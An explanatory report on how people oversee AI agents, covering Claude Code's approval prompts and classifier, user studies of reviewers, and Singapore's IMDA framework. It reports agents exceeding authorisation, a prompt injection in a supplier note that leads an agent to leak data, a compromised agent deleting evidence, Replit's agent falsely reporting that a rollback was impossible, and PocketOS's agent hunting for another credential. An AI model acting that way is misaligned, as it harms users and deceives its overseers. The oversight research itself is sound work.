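The largest published records are Anthropic's, on its coding agent, Claude Code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analyses millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic's models through their public API. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn on automatic approval. According to a summary on the wiki jc-aiwiki, users with fewer than 50 sessions turned it on in about 20% of sessions, and users with at least 750 did so in more than 40%.

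Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next. In effect, these experienced users have replaced approval checkpoints with live monitoring, and Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they step in when something seems unusual.

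More interruptions don't necessarily mean that users are paying closer attention. A user who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, because refusing the next step has the same effect. Anthropic adds that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users adjusting a default setting to suit them. The records also don't show whether the interruptions were justified or came in time.

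Claude Code users who keep approval prompts on approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the share at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%. Neither gives the number of prompts behind its figure. When Claude presents a plan before starting work, however, users reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many people approve single prompts by reflex. That is probably right, but a user may also reject a plan because it gave them a better idea, whereas there is little to object to in a command that lists the files in a folder.

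The 97% approval rate also leaves out actions that no longer trigger a prompt. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. The approval rate can therefore change when users exempt different commands, even if nobody has become more or less careful.

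### Why the approval rate says little by itself

Suppose the lender's loan agent proposes 1,000 decisions, of which 30 are wrong. A careful reviewer finds and rejects those 30. Another reviewer rejects 30 at random without reading the proposals. Both approve 97%, but on average the second reviewer catches about one wrong decision, lets 29 through and turns down 29 good ones. If the agent had made no mistakes, approving everything would have been correct.

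Singapore's framework for agents uses the override rate, the share of proposals that reviewers reject or change, as an indicator, but this rate has the same weakness. To tell the two reviewers apart, the lender has to know which proposals were wrong, and the simplest way is to add some proposals with known mistakes to the queue.

Anthropic ran a test of this kind with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

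The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. They were also working on a project that wasn't theirs, so they had nothing to lose if a file was deleted. A developer protecting a live database might well do better. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing the prompts, so it had a reason to want a low figure. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

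### A classifier in place of the prompt

The replacement, called auto mode, passes each potentially risky action to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks it. In the same experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly based on the work they were doing.

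The classifier also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's first tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not give the agent permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

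Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode did much worse on a harder, independent test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, missing 81% of the actions it should have blocked. Many of these were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. However, after Anthropic strengthened the classifier against attacks devised by the safety company Apollo Research, its miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

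A lender could not use any of these rates to predict results for its email agent, because the classifier's rules concern code, credentials and servers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. A classifier is most useful for approving routine requests, so that a reviewer has fewer to read.

### Professionals who oversee biased advice

Loan decisions are harder to oversee than dangerous commands, because the reviewer may share the AI's bias or have a different one. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

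The researchers first had 528 members of the public do two tasks. They added up as many sums as they could in five minutes, and they decided how much of an investment's proceeds to return to the person who had lent them the money. Models trained on the results then predicted how well each "applicant" would do. The professionals chose between two applicants 12 times, as if hiring or lending, and earned more money the better their chosen applicant performed.

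About a third of them decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" AI, which used both, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. Germans also tended to favour Germans, and Italians tended to favour Italians, a bias the fair AI did not remove.

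Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and contrast it with automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever the machine suggests. The professionals' frequent overrides did not remove the AI's discrimination, so a high override rate is no better evidence of good oversight than a low one.

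The payments may explain part of this, since participants earned more for picking applicants who performed well and nothing for being fair. The generic AI was also more accurate, at about 92% against 85%, so anyone who followed the warning could expect to lose money. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A lender that judges its reviewers only by how many loans go unpaid would give them a similar incentive.

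EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Warning participants did not prevent it either, although the EU AI Act relies partly on overseers staying aware of automation bias.

People sometimes follow biased advice much more closely. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* covers a University of Washington experiment in which participants picked three of five job candidates to interview, and their choices came to resemble the AI's biased suggestions. Four of the candidates were qualified and had equal credentials, so participants had little else to base their choices on. The applicants in the Joint Research Centre's study differed in education, income and interview score, which gave the professionals other reasons to disagree with the AI.

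### Approving a plan before the agent starts

Unlike an advice system, an agent carries out a series of steps, and a person can check the plan, the individual steps or the result. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied the first two kinds of check with 248 people recruited online. Each participant handled six everyday tasks, such as a currency exchange, a credit card payment and a travel booking, in a simulation with an agent built on GPT-3.5. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each step, some could do both, and some could do neither. The researchers chose three tasks where the agent's plan was correct and three where it was flawed.

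Participants were asked whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. Between 75% and 97% trusted the correct plans, depending on the task and group, but only 3% to 27% did not trust the flawed ones. Most people trusted the plan whether it was correct or flawed, and being able to edit it did not reliably change this.

The low figures make the problem look slightly worse than it is. The researchers rated the plan for the credit card payment as imperfect, but the agent still completed the task correctly in 78% of fully automatic runs, so trusting the plan was fairly reasonable. Participants failed more clearly on the currency exchange. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both into one step, although the agent could perform only one action per step. Every fully automatic run failed. At least 73% of participants in every group trusted the plan, even though a tutorial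 had explained the rule to them.

Editing raised the share of correct currency exchanges from zero to between 10% and 13%. But participants also edited three plans that had nothing wrong with them, and on average made each one worse. Both forms of involvement increased participants' workload.

Approving individual steps helped most in the travel task, where the plan was sound but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Approving only the plan could not have prevented this mistake, because the agent made it later. When people could intervene at each step, the share of correct results rose from about 5% to about 23%, so more than three quarters were still wrong.

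Since checking every step is tedious, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out where a few checkpoints would save the most time. They had observed that people who find an error usually read back through the agent's actions, correct the first wrong one and have the agent redo everything after it. If a ten-step task goes wrong at step three, a user who checks only at the end has eight steps to redo, while one who also checks after step five has three.

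In a trial with 48 people, checkpoints placed this way reduced task completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The method relies on the agent being able to redo a step, so it does not suit irreversible actions such as emailing customers.

### Approving a single action

A request can look harmless by itself and still be wrong because of what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. Some steps later, the agent asks for permission to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so a prompt that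 shows only this step gives them no reason to refuse.

The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens. Each volunteer decided whether to approve each of 12 requests from an agent handling email, documents or purchases. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
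| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Also the exact details, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect of the steps stated above the buttons | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Organising the facts seems to have helped further, but this is uncertain because only 20 people used each screen. After statistical adjustment, the estimated reduction in unsafe approvals was about 8 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved the same number of requests with each screen, 7 of 30.

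Better screens also take longer to review. One reviewer can handle about 220 requests an hour at 16 seconds a decision, but only about 110 at 33 seconds. If a lender improves the screen but keeps the same quota, its reviewers will probably catch no more mistakes than before.

The volunteers knew that their job was to approve or deny, but people notice far less when they are using an agent to get something else done. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants do realistic work, such as choosing a job candidate or handling email, with an agent that the researchers had compromised. In one scenario, a malicious email led the agent to steal information and delete the evidence. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack. Warnings worked better when they interrupted the work and were quick to check.

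### Checking finished work

After-the-fact review gives people more time, but they don't always use it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but broke a written requirement. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only the basics.

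Participants fixed these silent defects in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore cannot find its weak reviews by asking reviewers how confident they are.

Time spent was a better guide to whether people fixed the silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. When they fixed it, they also spent more of that time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking. Software that measures a reviewer's diligence by clicks and keystrokes could easily reward people who miss defects.

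A visible failure made people more alert, but not for long. When a silent defect came directly after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Both groups are small, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Success rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Everyone received the same feedback, so the improvement could be due to either feedback or practice.

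A clearer record of the agent's work does not necessarily help people catch its mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested several designs in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent searched the web to answer questions, and participants judged whether its answers were right.

In the second study, a flowchart of the agent's steps did worst. People recognised only 39% of the wrong answers with it, compared with 65% when they had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between designs. Those who missed an error often explained that the process had looked reasonable, and Grigorev approved the "terraform destroy" command for a similar reason.

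The third study combined the more successful features into a new screen and compared it with the ordinary log. People who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds with the new screen and 271 with the log. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% with the new screen and 73% with the log. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new screen and 3.6 with the log. A company that asked its staff which screen they felt surer with might therefore choose the new one because it made them more confident in their mistakes.

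### Why reviewers should not depend on the agent's own account

In the first of these studies, a participant ordering a pizza believed the agent's log, which showed three items added to the basket, but the basket held only two. The false report that Lemkin got from Replit's agent, that a rollback was impossible, was more serious. In both cases, the correct information was available outside the agent's report.

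Agents can also guess information they cannot find. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked the same participants to find out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. If the lender's loan agent could not open an applicant's payslip and guessed the income, the proposal might still look complete to the reviewer. A company therefore needs software that checks whether the agent opened every document it was supposed to read.

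An agent may finish its job but do things along the way that nobody authorised. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found this in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination of model and surrounding software. Completing the task was no evidence that an agent had stayed within its limits, so a reviewer who checks only the result will miss this kind of failure.

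The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic was concerned that an agent could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. When the company tried including the agent's messages and tool results, the classifier became worse at catching actions that went too far.

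Human reviewers need similar protection. Hossain and colleagues took the facts on their screens from software that records the agent's actions, never from the agent's own description of them. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the new screen showed a green tick for each requirement the agent said it had met, even when the claim was false. They suspect that the ticks contributed to people's misplaced confidence.

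Hiding the agent's explanation altogether would go too far. In the second study, some participants felt lost when the screen showed the result separately from the steps that led to it. The lender's reviewer could first see the recorded facts (which documents the agent opened, what it intends to send and to whom) and then the agent's reasons, labelled as the agent's own.

### Green's objection to relying on human oversight

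Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks better screens are not enough to address results like these. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies. They assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's errors, but in the experiments Green reviewed, people mostly could not.

According to Green, such a policy can be worse than useless because it makes a flawed system seem acceptable. A person is supposed to catch the system's mistakes, so the agency never has to show that it is good enough to use. If something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the employee who approved the decision. Similarly, a lender whose loan agent discriminates could point to its trained reviewers, even if they corrected as little as the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

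Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that any planned human oversight will work. The public would then have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the system.

One argument for human review is that approval in advance cannot cover everything an agent may do. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list every sequence of actions that a system designed to work without step-by-step instructions might take. Testing so many sequences thoroughly would also cost more than most companies can afford. Some mistakes will therefore appear only while the agent is working, and someone has to be able to recognise and stop them.

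They can also point out that people's performance varies with the screen they use. Reviewers in the approval-screen experiment accepted 55% of unsafe requests with the poorest screen and 24% with the best. A person may also know something the AI does not. For example, a reviewer who speaks to a loan applicant can find out that their income fell because of parental leave, in which case they may still be a safe borrower. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study thought they added value by judging an applicant's particular situation, but the experiment could not test this because it gave them the same six facts as the AI.

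Mitchell and colleagues argue more convincingly that agents need supervision while they run. But needing a supervisor does not mean the supervisor will notice mistakes, so their argument does not answer Green's point about evidence. Green would allow human oversight that has been shown to work. The main disagreement is over what a company should do when tests show that its reviewers miss mistakes. A company that believes in human review will want to train them or redesign the screen, while Green's view is that it should not use the system in the meantime. When someone could be refused a loan, Green's position seems right.

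A private lender has no voters to ask for approval, but it can adopt the other half of the proposal. Before launching an agent, it can require evidence that its reviewers catch the agent's mistakes, and let people who did not build the agent decide whether to launch it.

### From experiments to customer work

None of these experiments studied employees checking an agent's messages to real customers over months. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises oversight research in general for relying on artificial checking tasks or theory. Some of the findings should still apply to real workplaces better than others.

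Reviewers of customer work would probably also benefit from seeing the exact action, the original instruction and the relevant history. To tell that a refund promised in a polite email is wrong, a reviewer needs to check the fee rule and the customer's account, which is easier if both are on the same screen as the email.

Giving reviewers fewer requests and regular breaks also seems sensible, since the catch rate fell in long sessions. But fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because testers who clicked quickly may have reached 50 prompts sooner. The link between time and success may also arise partly because careful people take longer, so forcing a careless reviewer to wait ten minutes before clicking "approve" might achieve nothing.

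Results that depend on a visible failure are harder to apply to customer work. Programmers have automatic tests that can fail, whereas an email with the wrong balance looks like any other email. Most mistakes in customer work are therefore more like the silent defects, of which people fixed 39%. A company can create some warning signs, for example by having the lender's software compare every amount in a draft with the customer's account and mark any that do not match.

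Skill also affects how many mistakes people catch. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people, respectively. An experienced loan officer may have a similar advantage over a new employee, but the experiments with agents mostly used volunteers, online workers and programmers. The Joint Research Centre did recruit experienced professionals, and their experience did not prevent discrimination.

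Most participants had little to lose, which may have made them careless. Real employees have more reason to pay attention, but they also face pressure from quotas, managers and backlogs. GPT-3.5 also made many more mistakes than current models do, and people who rarely see mistakes have less reason to look for them.

The largest difference is how common mistakes are. In the approval-screen experiment, half of the requests were unsafe. Suppose the lender's email agent drafts 1,000 messages, only ten of them unsafe, and reviewers perform as they did with the best screen. They would stop about eight of the ten but also refuse about 140 of the 990 good messages, so roughly 19 out of 20 refusals would be mistaken. Managers would soon complain about the delays, and reviewers would learn to approve more messages, including some unsafe ones.

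## Singapore's framework for AI agents

Singapore's government also expects reviewers to tire and to trust agents too much, and its advice to companies on human oversight tries to allow for this. IMDA released its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It released version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated that version on 5 June. The additions in version 1.5 included company case studies and ways to check whether reviewers are still paying attention.

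The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It is voluntary, so a company faces no penalty merely for ignoring it.

### The four dimensions

IMDA divides its advice into four "dimensions". The first is to assess and limit the risks before launch. Some tasks suit ordinary software with fixed rules better than an agent. For other tasks, the company weighs how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. Access to sensitive data makes mistakes more harmful, while complex tasks and contact with outside systems make them more likely. Each agent should also have its own identity, linked to whoever is accountable for it, and users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

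The second dimension is to make people meaningfully accountable. The company decides what each team is responsible for and specifies in its contracts what its suppliers must do. This dimension also includes the advice on human oversight.

The third part is technical controls. The company tests the agent's whole workflow, not just its final answers, and introduces the agent gradually. For example, GovTech, the government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for use on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. The company should also decide which later changes, such as a supplier replacing the model, need a new review.

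The last dimension concerns the people who use agents. Customers should know that they are dealing with an agent and whom to contact if it goes wrong. Employees need training, partly because agents tend to take over the entry-level work that new staff learn from. After some years, a lender could have loan officers who have never assessed an application themselves and so cannot tell when the loan agent has assessed one badly.

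### When an agent should ask for approval

IMDA gives four kinds of trigger for an approval checkpoint. The last column applies them to the lender.

| Trigger | IMDA's examples | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | Editing sensitive data, final decisions in healthcare or legal matters, actions that may create liability | Refusing a loan |
| Irreversible | Permanently deleting data, sending communications, making payments | Emailing a customer their balance |
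| Atypical | Opening a database outside the agent's work, choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median | Closing 4,000 accounts when a normal batch is 40 |
| User-defined | Purchases above an amount the user has set | A manager asks to approve every refund |

"Actions that may create liability" could cover almost anything an agent tells a customer, so a company has to go through its agent's tools one by one and decide which uses of each need approval, rather than copy the list into its software.

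Atypical behaviour is harder to define in advance, because it requires a baseline of normal behaviour. An agent that has misunderstood its task may not flag its own actions as unusual, so the comparison with that baseline should happen outside the model. Even then, if the lender's software raises an alarm at twice the normal batch of 40 accounts, the database agent can wrongly close 79 without triggering it. A wrong decision may also look normal. For example, a loan agent may refuse an applicant because it misread a payslip, and refusals are routine for a loan agent.

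The user-defined trigger lets cautious users add checkpoints to those the company sets. A spending limit should apply to the day's total as well as to each purchase. Otherwise, an agent that needs approval to spend more than $500 could make ten purchases of $100 without approval.

### What reviewers see and what they need to know

IMDA recommends short, clear requests for approval that make the risk plain, rather than long logs or raw data. The requests can also include a confidence score.

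In the approval-screen experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people did worst when they saw only a short description of the action. The lender should therefore include the recipient, the amount and the customer's original request, and save space by arranging the facts well.

A confidence score also needs checking before anyone relies on it. About nine in ten of the loan agent's proposals with a 90% confidence score should turn out to be right. Otherwise the score is unreliable, and a high one may encourage the reviewer to stop reading.

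For straightforward actions, such as opening a database, IMDA suggests that the reviewer simply approve or reject. When the agent presents a plan, it may be more useful to let the reviewer edit it. For high-risk actions, the company can require a written reason before the reviewer approves or rejects. If only rejections needed a reason, reviewers could clear the queue more easily by approving. Somebody also has to read the reasons, or reviewers may paste in the same sentence each time.

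Training should cover the agent's common failures, such as inconsistent reasoning or reliance on an outdated policy. IMDA also warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did, so a reviewer still has to check the payslip even if the loan agent's argument is convincing.

People overseeing agents need to understand the work itself as well as the agents. IMDA's example is a person who builds software by vibe coding but lacks the engineering knowledge to judge whether the code is robust. At the lender, a customer service employee might spot a rude email but not know whether a loan refusal is sound.

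### Checking the reviewers

IMDA asks companies to audit human oversight regularly, and version 1.5 of its framework suggests measuring override rates and response times. Reviewers who rarely reject or change anything may be approving without thinking, and very quick decisions may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue.

A careful and a careless reviewer can have the same override rate, just as they can have the same approval rate. Suppose each receives 1,000 requests, ten of which contain errors, and each rejects ten. Both have an override rate of 1%, even if the careless reviewer chose the ten at random and the careful one made some mistakes.

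| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors rejected | 8 | 0.1 |
| Good requests rejected | 2 | 9.9 |
| Errors approved | 2 | 9.9 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |

The override rate also changes when the agent changes. If a better model makes two errors in 1,000 requests, the careful reviewer will catch 1.6 of them on average and wrongly reject about two good requests. The override rate falls from 1% to about 0.4%, and a manager might conclude that the reviewer has become careless. Setting a minimum override rate would make matters worse, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting good requests.

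If a request takes 20 seconds to read and a reviewer approves it in two, the response time shows that the reviewer did not read it. A long response time is much weaker evidence that the reviewer did read the request, because they may have left it open while doing something else.

IMDA also suggests using data analysis to find "outlier" reviewers, whose decisions differ markedly from the norm. This helps if most reviewers are careful. But if nine out of ten approve everything, the outlier is the careful reviewer who reads the requests. An unusual pattern is therefore a good reason to examine a reviewer's decisions, but not to tell them to decide more like their colleagues.

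The lender could tell the two reviewers apart with a planted-error test, which adds known mistakes to the queue, as Anthropic did with its testers. If it planted ten, the careful reviewer would catch about eight, while the careless one would have a 90% chance of catching none. The lender could instead have a second person recheck a random sample of real requests, but with one error in 100 requests, that person would have to recheck about 1,000 to come across ten errors.

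### When nobody can approve

IMDA wants automated monitoring to support human review, since people cannot watch everything an agent does. Software can raise an alert when an agent tries to open a system without permission, repeatedly fails to use a tool, or takes an unusual sequence of actions. Other agents can help monitor too. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may require pausing the agent until someone has assessed it. For a catastrophic malfunction, the company should be ready to shut the agent down and have another way of doing the work.

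IMDA recommends that companies refuse an agent's action by default when no reviewer is available to approve it, or when the action is new and the company has no approval policy for it.

Suppose the database agent asks at 2 a.m. to delete 40 dormant accounts, and the request expires after an hour without an answer. If the software refuses expired requests by default, the accounts are still there when staff arrive, and a reviewer can decide then. If it treated silence as approval, the agent would delete the accounts before anyone had reviewed the request.

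Waiting for approval can also do harm. If the agent detects a thief emptying a customer's account but needs approval to freeze it, an hour's delay may cost the customer their savings. The company can prepare by allowing the agent to take a temporary measure without approval, such as blocking outgoing payments for an hour, and by having a second reviewer on call. It should also track how many requests expire. If the number grows, the company probably has too few reviewers, and staff tired of the delays may start asking for the agent to have wider permissions.

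The refusal has to come from software that the agent cannot bypass. When PocketOS's agent had a problem with its credentials, it searched for another token, and an agent whose request is refused might do the same.

### How three companies arrange approval

**Dayos** lets its agent handle about 60% of IT requests without an engineer, requires an engineer's approval for another 30%, and keeps the agent away from the remaining 10%. For the first group, the agent proposes a solution, and the employee who sent the request confirms it or objects. The agent also records how it classified the request and how confident it was, for a reviewer who audits a sample every two weeks. According to IMDA, the agent replaced the company's ticketing system in 45 days, which saved $121,000 a year in licence costs.

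In the middle tier, the agent checks logs and connected systems to identify the probable cause, then proposes a fix. The highest tier includes changes to live software and permissions. Dayos may allow the agent to take some actions in this tier once safeguards have proved effective in real use.

The lowest tier includes requests for access, which Dayos treats as fully reversible. The company can withdraw an employee's access in seconds, but that does not undo the disclosure of a salary file the employee has already read, and the next audit may be two weeks away.

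The agent also sorts requests into tiers. A request for access and a change of permissions can sound similar, and if the agent puts a permission change in the wrong tier, no engineer will see it. Dayos would be safer if the agent's credentials did not allow it to change permissions, however it classified the request.

Tencent, the Chinese technology company, sets approval rules for each tool its coding agent, CodeBuddy, can use. The agent can read files without approval but needs it to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. It also needs approval to fetch material from the network or run a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). Approval of a shell command can be permanent for a project or for that command. Users can relax the settings for a prototype with no access to live systems and tighten them for a project that handles sensitive data.

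Permanent approval is surprising for shell commands, because they can edit and delete files too. The risk depends largely on how narrowly the user defines what they are approving. Tencent's CodeBuddy can also ask again when a command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious. In IMDA's example, a developer has approved a command that fetches a page of documentation, and a later command fetches the same page but also writes an unexpected file.

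CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language, including their side effects. In IMDA's example, the command backs up a database and, according to the explanation, does not modify the original. That is true, but the backup's file name includes the date but not the time, so the command will overwrite any backup already made that day, even if the new one then fails. The explanation does not mention this, so a developer would have to notice the problem in the command itself.

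**X0PA** sells recruitment software with agents that help assess and rank candidates. Recruiters and hiring managers make the decisions at the main stages, such as shortlisting and final selection. They see matching scores and the reasons for a ranking, and can override it. X0PA also trains them to recognise cases that its agents handle badly, such as unusual career paths, candidates with little data, and interviews in which an agent has missed something about how a person communicates.

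The shortlist is the harder of the two checkpoints. Suppose 500 people apply and the agent recommends 20. A recruiter who reads only those 20 applications can remove an unsuitable candidate but won't find an excellent one ranked 300th. People with unusual careers are especially likely to be ranked low, according to the training that X0PA itself provides. The recruiter could also read 20 applications chosen at random from the other 480 to get at least some idea of whom the company is missing.

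X0PA can use recruiters' overrides to refine its system, which helps when the recruiter is right. But in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals tended to favour applicants of their own nationality, and a system that learned from such choices could pick up the same preference.

### Irreversible actions at scale

IMDA accepts in its summary that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale. But its examples of irreversible actions include sending communications, which an email agent does routinely.

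The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) has described the framework more strictly than IMDA does. In a written reply to Parliament on 6 May, it said that organisations should not let high-stakes or irreversible actions happen without human review. Taken literally, this would require a person to review every email before an agent sends it, because sending an email is irreversible.

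If the lender's email agent writes 3,000 replies a day and each takes 33 seconds to review, as with the best screen in the approval experiment, the reviews would take 27.5 hours a day. The lender would need five people who did little else. This might still take less time than writing the replies by hand, but those five people would be doing the kind of repetitive approval that produces alert fatigue.

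The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because a company can require approval for certain actions without watching everything an agent does. This works well for a database agent that rarely deletes anything, but it helps little if every task an agent performs ends in an irreversible action.

IMDA's wording gives companies more discretion than the ministry's reply does. Version 1.5, published two weeks after the reply, presents the four triggers as things that checkpoints "can include". It also describes an agent that asks for approval only at critical steps, and one example of such a step is a payment above a predefined amount. Smaller payments would then go through without approval, although payments are on the list of irreversible actions.

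Ministers have since made a similar point. In October, the minister, Josephine Teo, wrote that human oversight should be stronger where the potential impact is bigger, according to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable*. In a speech on 5 November, covered in Lianhe Zaobao's *政府建立统一监督机制 追踪AI代理操作防范风险*, Tan Kiat How, another member of the government, pointed out that drafting a mistaken email is very different from sending it. Government agencies are to apply stricter controls when agents make payments, send official messages or delete data, including human approval "where necessary", which suggests that approval will not always be required.

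Sometimes a person can approve limits instead of individual actions. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, does this with an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises the agent to use certain employee records and caps expense claims and the total bank transfer. According to IMDA, secure hardware then checks every action against those limits and blocks anything outside them. A false expense claim below the cap could still get through, so this approach works best when mistakes within the limits are easy to correct.

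Similarly, the lender's emails that only give opening hours or confirm receipt of a document could go out without approval, as long as software restricts the agent to a fixed text and the customer's own address. Emails that promise money, refuse something or contain personal data would wait for a reviewer. This seems the most sensible reading of the framework, though it falls short of what the ministry told Parliament in May.

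### What the government has told Parliament

Members of Parliament have asked several times whether any of this will become compulsory. In October 2025, before the framework existed, MDDI (2025) replied that broad laws, such as those on personal data and workplace fairness, already covered many of the risks. When a member asked in February 2026 how the government would audit AI models for compliance with its governance framework, MDDI (2026) answered that testing standards were still developing.

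Sylvia Lim, an opposition MP, asked what would cause the government to turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. In its May reply, MDDI did not say what would lead it to do so, but said it would watch how different sectors used agents, learn from practice abroad and adjust the framework as necessary.

In July, Alex Yeo asked whether the ministry would mandate meaningful human oversight of fully automated decisions that materially affect people, such as employment decisions. MDDI (2026) did not commit to doing so. It replied on 7 July that the need for regulation depends on how a company uses the technology, what harm may result and whether existing measures deal with that harm. For instance, employers who use AI will still have to meet the fair hiring requirements of the upcoming Workplace Fairness Act. The ministry promised to act in good time where existing measures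 fall short and the government can design a suitable response. As evidence, it cited the law the government had passed against digitally manipulated content of election candidates.

The ministry added that sector-specific guidelines may not be "for compliance at the outset", but give regulators useful feedback for later policy. A voluntary framework could therefore be a first step towards a binding one. In August, another member asked about mandatory requirements and the standard of care that deployers owe. MDDI (2026) replied by summarising the framework and referring to the July answer.

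The government went somewhat further on 6 October. An OpenAI agent had broken into a health data portal run by the Australian government, and seven members had asked about the risks of AI. In a written reply, reported in CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, Teo said Singapore was studying whether high-risk uses need new safety measures. For essential services and other higher-risk uses, these could include more rigorous testing, independently verifiable evidence that safeguards work, tighter controls on deployment and stronger regulatory oversight.

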